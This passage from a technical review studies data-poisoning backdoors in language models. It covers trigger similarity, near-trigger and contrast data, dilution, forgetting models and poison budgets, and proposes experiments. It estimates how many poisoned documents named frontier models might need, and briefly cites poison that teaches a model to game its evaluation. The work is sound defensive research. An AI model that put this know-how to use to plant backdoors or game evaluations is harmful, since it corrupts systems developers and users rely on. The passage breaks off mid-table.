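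Neither measure depends on the model, but models differ in which text they treat as similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested backdoored models on random subsets of the trigger's tokens in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, while Phi-4-mini responded much less to partial triggers. Some models relied on one particular token, and others responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The team found no clear pattern by model size.

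A third measure compares the model's internal representations of two texts, for example by cosine similarity. The result depends on the layer compared. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. With sunglasses as the trigger, neuron activations for clean and triggered photographs had a correlation of 0.60 in the last convolutional layer but 0.33 in the last fully connected layer.

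Studies of harmless language-switching triggers show a similar problem in text:

- *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model that switches from English to French. Simple classifiers trained to read the language from the internal representation still labelled triggered text as English through the middle and later layers.
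- *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that respond to a trigger with those that encode the output language. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set, was 0.33 to 0.43. For sets of equal size, that means they share 50 to 60 percent of their heads.
- *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the behaviour.

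Two texts can therefore be close in a representation that has little to do with the backdoor, or far apart in one that only detects the trigger.

The interference explanation is about the fourth measure, gradient overlap, because this measures how much a training step on the clean text changes the poison's loss. It depends on the model's errors as well as the text's appearance. If the model already predicts the continuation of a near-trigger document well, the document's gradient is small, so training on it barely affects the backdoor, however similar it looks to the trigger.

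The one-weight model shows why the timing of the measurement matters. Let *p* be the output on a triggered prompt, and let near-trigger text activate the weight *r* times as strongly as the trigger does.

1. The gradient of the poison's loss is −2*a*(1 − *p*).
2. The near-trigger text produces an output of *rp* where the target is 0, so its gradient is 2*r*²*ap*.
3. The product is −4*r*²*a*²*p*(1 − *p*).

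The overlap is zero before the model has learned anything about the trigger, largest at *p* = 0.5, and zero again once the backdoor is complete. An experimenter who measures it in an unpoisoned model could therefore wrongly conclude that near-trigger text is harmless to the backdoor. Measuring it in a model poisoned with about N50 documents would be better.

### A broad association that narrows

Pythia's response to a phrase similar to the trigger hints at how the German backdoor forms. Batches of pure poison made the model switch to German on that phrase as well as on the trigger, but not on other prompts, so it had linked German to something broader than the exact trigger but narrower than text in general. Clean training quickly removed the response to the similar phrase, while the backdoor itself weakened by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in clean training. Souly and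 colleagues tracked the response to the similar phrase by near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with that phrase on which the model does not switch language. This accuracy did not fall when they mixed poison with clean data from the start.

One interpretation is that the network first learns a broad association, perhaps between odd Latin-looking phrases and German. Clean text would then remove the response to similar phrases while leaving the response to the exact trigger mostly intact.

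But the same result could occur without any narrowing. Suppose the model switches language when its tendency towards German exceeds 1, and this tendency is 2.0 after the trigger and 1.1 after the similar phrase. If clean training weakens both by 10 percent, they fall to 1.8 and 0.99. The trigger still causes a switch and the similar phrase no longer does, but the ratio between the two tendencies has not changed. Measuring the probability of German after each phrase, instead of counting switches, would show whether the association narrows.

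Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the association starts broad. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied a backdoor that required two ordinary words in different parts of a prompt, in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to label the emotion in short messages. With about 160 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 81.5 percent, and one of the words on its own set off the behaviour 33 percent of the time. With about 480, those figures were 96.2 and 3.4 percent. The training data also contained clean examples with incomplete or misplaced triggers, and their number rose with the number of poisoned examples, so either increase could have caused the narrowing.

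### What near-misses do to a backdoor

In the face-recognition study, three of the ten people in the training data happened to wear ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs. When the team tested the sunglasses backdoor on 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one pair ever set it off. After the team removed the three people with eyeglasses and retrained, all 15 pairs set it off every time. The retrained models also had to tell apart only seven people instead of ten, which may account for part of the change. But adding correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas made a bandana backdoor much more specific.

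Text classifiers behave similarly. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used a whole sentence as the trigger for a film-review classifier. The full sentence worked on 96 percent of reviews, and three fragments of it worked on 94, 93 and 40 percent. Across five datasets, fragments triggered the behaviour 55 to 99 percent of the time on average. The averages were only 4 to 10 percent in a version trained with clean examples that contained part of the trigger. The researchers also changed which weights they trained, so the clean examples may not account for the whole drop.

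The attack success rate changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset. Near-misses could still raise N50, though. The film-review data contained more than 1,000 poisoned examples, which is probably so far above the threshold that even a large rise in N50 would not be visible in the success rate.

In one series of experiments, Huang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by fixing the poison at about 480 examples and varying the number of clean near-misses. Halving that number raised the rate of false activation by a single word from about 3 to 35 percent. Increasing it sometimes lowered the attack success rate slightly.

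*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuning study of a safety classifier in which correctly labelled near-misses raised the number of poisoned examples needed from about 32 to 256, while loosely related text did not.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues also reveal a limit of the one-weight model. Their training data appear to have contained five near-misses for every poisoned example. With *N* poisoned examples, the model's output on the trigger is then

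*N* / (*N* + 5*r*²*N* + *K*),

which can never exceed 1/(1 + 5*r*²). If a near-miss activates the weight half as strongly as the trigger, the output stays below 0.44 however much poison there is. Yet the attack success rate was close to 100 percent in most models with enough poison. The networks probably learned a feature for the complete combination, which would have reduced *r* during training. Near-trigger text may therefore weaken a backdoor only until the network learns to tell the two apart.

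### The near-trigger density experiment

With a three-word trigger, experimenters can vary how closely clean text resembles the trigger separately from whether any single word predicts German. If clean documents contain the first two words but never the third, the third word still predicts German perfectly. If each word appears on its own in some clean documents, no single word reliably predicts German, even though each of these documents resembles the trigger less than one with two of its words.

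The experimenter trains a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. Near-trigger documents are English documents with some of the trigger words inserted and the continuation unchanged. Each one replaces an ordinary document, so the amount of data stays fixed. Every condition uses the same sets of poisoned documents. The table gives predictions for 1,000 near-trigger documents and a baseline N50 of 150. The interference column is calculated on the assumption that each word contributes a third of the trigger's activation, so *r* is 1/3 for one word and 2/3 for two.

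| Trigger words in the near-trigger documents | Simplest reliable cue | N50 under interference | N50 under a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any one word | 150 | 150 |
| First word only | Second or third word | 260 | About 150 |
| First and second words | Third word | 590 | About 150 |
| One word, each equally often | Any two words | 260 | Jumps |
| Two words, each pair equally often | All three words | 590 | Jumps further |

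Under the interference explanation, clean documents that contain both the first and second words of the trigger should raise N50 more than clean documents that each contain one trigger word, chosen in rotation, because the two-word documents overlap more with the poison. Under the shortcut explanation, the opposite should happen, because rotating the word leaves no single word that the network can rely on.

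Memorization and spare capacity both predict little change in any row, since near-trigger documents are about as hard to learn as the ordinary documents they replace. Partial activation alone is not evidence against memorization, because the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested responded to partial triggers and also reproduced poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones.

Varying the amount of near-trigger text provides a further test. With 250, 1,000 and 4,000 documents containing two trigger words, the one-weight formula gives N50 values of about 260, 590 and 1,930. A shortcut learner should also need more poison once the simple cues stop working, but more near-trigger documents of the same kind should then raise N50 only slightly.

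The values of *r* in the table are placeholders. Before the main runs, the experimenter should measure the gradient overlap for each kind of text in a pilot model near N50 and use it to predict the size of each effect. The overlap may change during training. If clean text contains only the first two words of the trigger, the network may come to rely on the third instead, which would shrink the overlap. Measuring the overlap at several checkpoints would show whether a small rise in N50 came from low overlap at the start or from the network learning to avoid the interference.

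The experimenter should test false activation on near-trigger phrases that appeared in the training data and on ones that did not. The experimenter should compare models with similar attack success rates, because a stronger backdoor may respond to more phrases. If adding clean near-trigger text to the training data reduces false activation without raising N50, the network has learned a narrower rule without needing more poison.

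Four kinds of text in three amounts each, plus the baseline, make 13 conditions. Each condition gets 27 runs, as in the grid of widths and data sizes, for a total of 351. Together, these runs use about 2 percent of the compute needed to train one 13-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter.

### Interference or a harder rule

A rise in N50 would not be enough to establish interference, because near-misses also change the rule the network has to learn, from "this word means German" to "these three words together mean German". The more complicated rule may need more examples even if no clean document ever weakens it.

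*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) analyzes a classifier that makes the best possible predictions from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Its prediction on a triggered input depends on how common clean data are at that same point, so near-misses that it can distinguish from the trigger have no effect. With a real network, near-misses might increase the amount of poison required, either because the network uses the same weights for near-misses and triggered text (interference) or because it has trouble finding the rule that separates them.

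The experimenter can distinguish these by adding a trigger that is equally hard to learn but has no near-misses in the data. Adding words to the trigger would not achieve this, because each extra word gives the network another cue and nothing in the data requires it to use them all. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) compared triggers of one to five words and found that longer ones worked slightly better and caused fewer false activations. Triggers based on sentence structure are a better candidate. *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks* (2021) reports that such attacks became much less successful in difficult settings, including low poison rates, and attributes this to the triggers being harder to learn.

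To make the two triggers equally difficult, the experimenter can train a simple classifier on the internal representations of an unpoisoned model. The classifier has to distinguish the full three-word trigger from pairs of its words, and a structural trigger's sentence pattern from ordinary text. The experimenter picks a sentence pattern that takes the classifier about as many labelled examples to learn as the three-word phrase does, then removes from the corpus any clean documents that nearly match the pattern.

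The comparison also needs the documents with only the first and second words, because they resemble the trigger without making the rule harder. The table shows the expected N50 if only one of the two causes operates, where *H* is the unknown N50 for the harder rule.

| Condition | Only interference matters | Only difficulty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cue, no near-misses | 150 | 150 |
| Simple cue, near-misses | 590 | 150 |
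| Hard rule, no near-misses | 150 | *H* |
| Hard rule, near-misses | 590 | *H* |

If both causes operate, N50 should be higher in the other three conditions, and highest where the rule is hard and the data contain near-misses. The match in difficulty will be imperfect, because a rule that a classifier can easily read from a finished model may still be hard for a network to learn during training. Repeating the comparison with two or three sentence patterns would show how much the result depends on the pattern chosen.

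## Diluting and spacing the poison

Researchers usually call adding more clean text "dilution", and most of that text neither contains nor resembles the trigger. The term covers three different changes. An experimenter can add unrelated data, which has little in common with the poison. They can add contrast data, which has the poison's task and format but neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Or they can spread the same poisoned documents over more weight updates, with more clean training between them. A larger corpus usually combines all three changes, although they can move N50 in opposite directions.

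### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues studied planted behaviours that never appear openly in the training data. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked them ordinary questions.

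A copy trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists always answered in English. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

Two other experiments gave similar results using poison that wasn't written by a model. In the first, the poisoned examples showed a user called Michael asking for a bird species and getting an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Training on such names can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. In the clean examples, other users made requests and got names from the same book that are still in use. In the second experiment, a small network classified handwritten digits. The poison was digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, labelled as 7. The clean data were digits 0 to 4 without the patch, labelled correctly. The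 team tested the patch on digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were never poisoned.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with poison only | Rate with clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading a patched digit as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

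Longer training does not explain the rise. The control for the German experiment, described earlier, ruled that out for the largest mixture. In the digit experiment, every run had 1,500 updates, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without clean data and only about 8 times with it, yet the backdoor became stronger when clean data was added.

The trigger is essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to zero in all nine.

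### One weight for the task and one for the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always occurs with a request to continue a list, so the model cannot learn from them which of the two predicts German. Clean lists provide evidence that the request alone does not predict German.

The one-weight formula has no way to represent this ambiguity, but a second weight is enough. Let *u* be what the task contributes to the output on a poisoned example, and *v* what the trigger contributes. The *P* poisoned examples contain both features and have a target of 1. The *C* contrast examples contain only the task and have a target of 0. Training then minimizes

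*P*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *Cu*² + *au*² + *cv*²,

where *a* and *c* are penalties for moving the two weights, measured in numbers of examples. The task is a much larger part of the input than a single name, so a small change to its weight has a big effect, and *a* is much smaller than *c*.

1. Setting the slope in *u* to zero gives *P*(1 − *u* − *v*) = (*C* + *a*)*u*.
2. Setting the slope in *v* to zero gives *P*(1 − *u* − *v*) = *cv*.
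3. The left sides are equal, so *u* = *cv*/(*C* + *a*).
4. Substituting this into the second equation gives

*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*C* + *a*)).

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the output for it is *v*. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and round-number penalties of *a* = 100 and *c* = 1,000.

| Contrast examples | Task contribution *u* | Trigger contribution *v* |
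|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

Without contrast data, training ties the poisoned behavior almost entirely to the task, because that is the easier change. As contrast data accumulate, they rule out the task as the cue, and the behavior comes to depend on the trigger.

Setting *v* to one half gives the poison budget:

N50 = *c* / (1 − *c*/(*C* + *a*)).

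With these penalties, N50 is 11,000 with 1,000 contrast examples, 1,110 with 10,000, and 1,010 with 100,000. With fewer than 900 contrast examples, no amount of poison is enough. Adding contrast examples therefore lowers N50 towards *c*, where the count rule holds.

The model's predictions match the general shape of the results but not all the details. For a training set of fixed size, it predicts that the backdoor will be strongest when half the examples are poisoned, provided the clean examples match the poisoned ones perfectly apart from the trigger. In the German experiment, the backdoor was strongest at 30 to 35 percent poison. The formula gives a peak at 30 percent only if each clean list counts about a fifth as much as a perfectly matched one, which seems low for lists written in response to the same kind of prompt. The model also predicts that poison alone never works, but Gemma-3-4b-it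 learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

### Support for the shortcut account, and its limits

Contrast data made the backdoor easier to plant, as the shortcut explanation predicts, whereas memorization predicts little change.

Internal measurements also support the attribution account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted a model's internal representation in the direction associated with answering in German. For a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names. For a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, it was 600 units with Michael and only about 30 with other names. The poison alone had produced a tendency towards German on all prompts, but it was too weak to show in the answers. The clean data made this tendency much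 stronger on prompts with Michael and weaker on the rest.

Repetition was not necessary either. Models trained once on each of 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones answered Michael in German 84 percent of the time. Models trained ten times on each of a tenth as many lists did so 72 to 77 percent of the time.

However, this experiment could hardly have favoured memorization, because a network that had memorized Michael's lists word for word would recite numbers, not produce German. The result shows that a network can learn a backdoor as a general rule, but not that it does so when the poisoned documents contain the behaviour explicitly, as they do in the pretraining experiments.

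When the behaviour is explicit, contrast data may only narrow a backdoor that the poison has already created. In the digit experiment, for example, the poisoned digits were from 0 to 4, and the network almost always classified patched digits in that range as 7, with or without clean data. Without clean data, it also classified 83.5 percent of the unpatched digits in that range as 7, and adding clean digits removed that error.

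A pretraining corpus also already contains much contrast data. The carrier text in the German backdoor for Pythia was ordinary English, and in millions of clean documents ordinary English continues in English. The term *c*/(*C* + *a*) is therefore already close to zero, so more contrast data can barely lower N50. Three nonsense words are also probably easier for a network to pick out than a common first name, which makes *c* smaller. If *c* and *a* were both 100, *v* would be 0.50 with no contrast data, and adding it could at most double *v*.

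### Unrelated data and the smallest effective dose

Unrelated data generally cannot replace contrast data. When Clarke and colleagues swapped all the clean lists for general instructions and answers, none of the model's answers were in German. General instructions also had no effect in the bird experiment. The exception was a test in which the poison showed a model gaming its evaluation criteria under a distinctive system prompt. The rate of misaligned answers under that prompt was 6.7 percent with poison alone, 9.7 percent with general instructions added, and 15.7 percent with closely matched clean data added instead.

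Unrelated data can also weaken a backdoor, and the effect seems to depend on where the data comes from. The team trained models on 10,000 poisoned lists, 10,000 clean lists and 10,000 general instructions. The rate of German answers was 28.4 percent when the original model had written the responses to the general instructions and 10.4 percent when those responses came from an existing dataset, with the same amount of contrast data in both cases. This fits the low-interference explanation, because a model's own responses are easy for it to predict and so produce small gradients, but the team did not measure gradients.

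No amount of contrast data helps if there is too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists, the results depended steeply on the number of poisoned lists. Each rate below is the average of the best results from three runs.

| Poisoned lists | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 21.3% |
| 650 | 40.7% |
| 1,500 | 78.0% |
| 5,000 | 86.7% |

Near this threshold, clean data did weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates in two runs were both 16 percent with 50,000 clean lists, but 0 and 2 percent with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, all the runs peaked between 42 and 62 percent, even with 400,000 clean lists. An experiment could therefore appear to support a count rule or to show that dilution works, depending on whether it tested only 1,500 or only 500 poisoned lists.

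Clarke and colleagues observe that the threshold is near one poisoned example per batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. Poisoning cannot always require that much. Souly and colleagues used a batch size of 1 when they trained the German backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo, so in their largest dataset at most one update in a thousand contained poison. In their 13-billion-parameter models, one poisoned document per batch would have required batches of about a billion tokens. The threshold may be specific to hidden traits, which leave only a faint signal in each example.

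The post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that, in fine-tuning experiments on a planted preference, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This seemed to follow the rate rule, since both mixtures were 40 percent poison, but the count rule would also predict equal results if 2,000 examples were already more than enough. Clarke and colleagues found that the same poisoned fraction could produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one.

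### Batch density, order and fading

Spreading the poison out changes how many updates contain it and how much clean training follows each one. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia with poisoned batches in which 10, 25 or 50 percent of the documents were German-switching ones, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. At a given density of poisoned documents per batch, the model needed about the same total number of them however often the batches came, but it needed more at higher densities.

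They suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. One possible reason is that the optimizer combines all the examples in a batch into one update, whose size depends mainly on the learning rate. As a result, 512 poisoned documents in a batch do not move the weights five times as far as 102. Scattered web pages would rarely share a batch, so this effect matters more for interpreting experiments than for estimating risk.

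The order of the data also mattered when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama. Spacing the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best. With 10,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor at the start of training but not at the end. This is surprising, because early poison has more time to fade. The ordinary instruction data must have made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one already there. With less instruction data beforehand, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end. The early backdoor was probably only partial, since they describe poisoning at the start as mostly ineffective overall.

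Backdoors fade at different rates during later clean training. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded more and more slowly. Models that received the poison in different mixtures followed different curves, and one in which the backdoor's success rate fell faster at first had the higher rate after 3,000 steps. In Llama, poison at the start of fine-tuning had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples. Targeted data worked much faster, with about 100 examples of German questions answered in English bringing the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30 percent.

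Models can also forget ordinary training text. Wei and colleagues found this for text that was inserted early in pretraining and did not appear again. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* showed exam questions to a 7-billion-parameter model four times each, which raised its scores by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more training updates, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

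### A model of forgetting

A simple model shows how fading would affect the number of poisoned documents needed. Suppose each poisoned document adds *g* to the backdoor's strength, and each update then removes a fraction *f* of its current strength.

1. After *s* further updates, a document's contribution has shrunk to *g*(1 − *f*)^*s*, which is close to *g*e^(−*fs*).
2. If *N* documents are spread evenly over *T* updates, the average share that survives to the end is (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*, where *x* = *fT*.
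3. The final strength is therefore *Ng*(1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*.
4. To reach the same strength as without forgetting, the attacker has to multiply the number of documents by

*x* / (1 − e^(−*x*)).

The last column below shows how fast the budget grows with the length of the run, expressed as an exponent like those used earlier.

| *x* | Budget multiplied by | Exponent at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
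| 1 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The attacker's budget follows the count rule on short runs. On long runs it follows the rate rule, because only the most recent poison still has an effect and the attacker has to keep supplying it at a constant rate.

Part of *f* comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a typical decay setting of 0.1, each update shrinks the weights by 0.003 percent, so about 5 percent of an early contribution remains after 100,000 updates. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that models forgot exam questions even faster than weight decay alone would imply. From published training settings, it estimates that the direct contribution of the first 40 percent of training has vanished from the finished OLMo-7B, and that of the first 10 percent from Llama 3 405B.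 If "vanished" means that less than 1 percent survives, *x* is roughly 8 for OLMo-7B and 5 for Llama 3. The budget would then be five to eight times as large as it would be without forgetting.

The main pretraining series could not have shown this. The same study found that a model with 5.9 times as many parameters took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. If backdoors behave the same way, *x* was about the same at every model size in that series. The runs with half and double data are consistent with *x* being as high as 1.9 at 20 tokens per parameter.

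### Where the forgetting model fails

The learning-rate experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo tests this model. A higher learning rate should increase both *g* and *f* in proportion, so with little forgetting, a 16-fold increase should cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to about 6. Souly and colleagues found that the number fell only to 20, so the model overpredicts the effect.

The predicted number falls by the right amount if we assume more forgetting, with *x* equal to about 0.25 at the lower learning rate in a dataset of 1,000 examples. But the same value implies that the German backdoor should need about four times as much poison in 10,000 examples as in 1,000, and about 39 times as much in 100,000. It actually needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes, so no single value of *x* fits both results.

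The assumption of a constant share is probably wrong. If fading slows over time, as it did in Pythia, old poison retains more of its effect than the model predicts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that forgetting of newly taught facts follows a power law in the number of training steps. Suppose the surviving share of a contribution after *s* updates is proportional to *s*^(−*p*), with *p* below 1. The average surviving share over an evenly poisoned run of *T* updates is then proportional to *T*^(−*p*), so the amount of poison needed grows as *T*^*p*. With *p* = 0.1, a run 100 times longer needs only about 1.6 times as much poison. A team could therefore measure how fast one backdoor fades and use the result to predict how N50 grows with run length.

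According to that study of factual knowledge, a model never learns a fact if exposures to it are too far apart, and smaller batches shorten the longest interval that works. Small batches also prevented the hidden German backdoor when poison was scarce. A strict limit on spacing would make a backdoor's success depend on the poisoning rate.

The model also predicts that poison works best at the end of the run, when the least training remains. But in Llama, evenly spaced poison worked better than late poison, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that models remembered exam questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly. A document may add more when the model has partly forgotten the previous one than when it comes straight after it, so *g* may depend on spacing.

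### Crossing the type of clean data with the spacing

An experimenter can separate these effects by varying both the type of clean data and the timing of the poison in the same set of runs. The planted behaviour is again the switch to German, and all the carrier text is legal prose. The experimenter removes all other legal documents from the base corpus, because otherwise ordinary training would already supply the contrast. A model with 100 million parameters first trains on a billion clean tokens to learn some English, then on 2 billion more that include the poison.

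Half of those 2 billion tokens are the same web text in every run. The other half is more web text, computer code, or clean legal documents that continue in English. The experimenter replaces data instead of adding it, so the number of updates stays fixed. The poison appears in the first tenth of the run, in the last tenth, evenly throughout, or in evenly spaced batches that each contain eight poisoned documents. The learning rate stays constant, so early and late poison get updates of similar size.

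The forgetting model predicts how much each timing multiplies the budget.

| Timing of the poison | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tenth | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Evenly throughout | 1.05 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| First tenth | 1.1 | 2.6 | 17 |

The ratio of N50 for early poison to N50 for late poison measures forgetting, and the overall level of N50 measures how easily the model learns the backdoor. If the clean legal documents lower N50 by the same factor wherever the poison is placed in training, they help the model attribute German to the trigger. If they mainly change the ratio, they affect how long the backdoor lasts. If the ratio is the same for all three types of clean data, that would suggest weight decay causes the forgetting, which could be tested by repeating a few settings without weight decay. If evenly spaced poison works better than late poison, forgetting alone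 cannot explain the effect of timing.

The experimenter should test the trigger on recipes as well as on new legal documents, because a recipe with the trigger added lacks the legal style, much as a question from Michael contained the name without the number list. The two-weight model predicts that clean legal documents will lower N50 most on recipes. The clean documents should also stop the model from switching to German on legal prompts without the trigger. If N50 on recipes does not change, an explicit behaviour probably does not need contrast data the way the hidden one did.

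Three types of clean data and four arrangements of the poison make 12 conditions. Running each condition 27 times takes about 2 percent of the compute needed to train one 13-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, provided the runs share the first billion tokens of training.

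## What the results would mean for frontier pretraining

Most of the proposed experiments use models of 100 million parameters, and the largest published series stops at 260 billion tokens. Developers pretrain current large models on 15 to 33 trillion tokens. This difference in the amount of text could change the result, and so could other differences.

### How frontier training differs from the experiments

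The companies with the strongest models do not publish their token counts, so the table uses open-weight models instead. Its figures come from *DeepSeek-V4*; *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes another Chinese model; and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token. The ratios are calculated from the published totals.

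| Model | Pretraining tokens | Total parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the main poisoning series | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 284 billion | 113 | 2,460 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 29.2 trillion | 230 billion | 127 | 2,980 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 379 billion | 40 | 640 |
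| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 trillion | 35 billion | 630 | 630 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 22 trillion | 5.1 billion | 4,350 | 4,350 |

Gu and colleagues' results with invented biographies suggest that a backdoor needs about 1.4 poisoned documents for every training token per parameter, or the minimum number needed to learn it at all, whichever is larger. If so, the 32B K2-Horizon model would need about 880 poisoned documents and the 3.7B model about 6,000, while the two largest models in the table would need only the minimum. Small, heavily trained models would then be the hardest to poison and flagship models the easiest.

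Batches are also much larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grew to 94.4 million tokens, so one poisoned document of average length would supply about a 56,000th of an update, compared with a 1,024th in the Pythia experiments. No study has tested whether a document still has its full effect when it makes up so little of a batch. But larger batches also reduce the number of updates. At full batch size, 33 trillion tokens take about 350,000 updates, only 2.4 times as many as Pythia needed for 300 billion. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's learning rate of 0.0002 and weight decay of 0.1, *x* in the forgetting model is about 7, no higher than the estimate for the much smaller OLMo-7B. Forgetting through weight decay therefore need not get worse as training sets grow.

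The pretraining studies by Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. Most of the largest models in the table are mixtures of experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token passes through 6 of 384 experts per layer, and in the first three layers a fixed rule picks the experts based on the token's identity. In those three layers, the pieces of a nonsense phrase would always reach the same few experts. These experts see only a small share of all other text, so that text might interfere less with what the model learned about the phrase. But *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, so copies of a poisoned document might have more effect in them.

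Much pretraining text no longer comes straight from the web. DeepSeek filters out automatically generated and templated pages, and about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting web text with a model removed the signal from gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Rewriting may therefore protect best against the gibberish backdoor, the kind of poison with the strongest evidence for a count rule.

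Training also continues long after pretraining on web text. The largest K2-Horizon model went through mid-training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, then reinforcement learning in five domains, then fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. The fine-tuning alone used more tokens than the pretraining of the largest model in the poisoning series.

### What different exponents would imply

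Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows as the amount of training data to the power *b*, starting from 250 documents at 260 billion tokens. At 26 trillion tokens, the attack would need 250 × 100^*b* documents. This calculation is illustrative, not a measurement or forecast from any of the papers.

| *b* | Poisoned documents at 26 trillion tokens | Share of training tokens |
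|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.0000016% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.0000026% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.0000065% |
| 1 | 25,000 | 0.00016% |

The main pretraining series rules out values of *b* much above 0.30, so only the first three rows continue its trend. But *b* is *a* − *c*, where *a* is how strongly more data raises the budget and *c* is how strongly a larger model lowers it. If *a* and *c* were both 0.5, poisoning DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scaled up parameters and data together, would still take about 250 documents. Poisoning the 32B K2-Horizon model, which has 85 times the data of the 13-billion-parameter model but only 2.7 times the parameters, would take about 1,400. The width-by-data grid would measure *a* and *c* separately.

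Graf and colleagues' results suggest that poison counts may matter outside backdoors too. They added trigger-free text favouring one company over a rival to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The poison-token counts below are calculated from their published settings.

| Model | Poison rate | Poison tokens | Rise in preference for the company |
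|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned examples had similar effects even when the poisoning rates differed tenfold. But model size and data also grew together here, so the same two exponents could be cancelling.

Even a precise value of *b* would be risky to extrapolate. The main series covers a 22-fold range of data, and the table extends it by another factor of 100. An error of 0.1 in *b* changes the answer by a factor of 1.6, which is tolerable, but a bend in the curve would be much worse. Fitted to the same two points, the one-weight model gave about 20,000 documents at 33 trillion tokens, and a power law gave about 1,000. If crowding matters, the bend should come near 100 tokens per parameter, which is beyond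 the published backdoor series but within the range of current models. Training a small model on 2,000 tokens per parameter would be a better test for such a bend than training a larger model on 20.

### What each explanation would mean for a developer

The four explanations lead to different advice about which ordinary practices already protect a model.

| If this explanation is right | More clean tokens per parameter | Clean uses of a common trigger phrase | Deduplication | Checking documents one at a time |
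|---|---|---|---|---|
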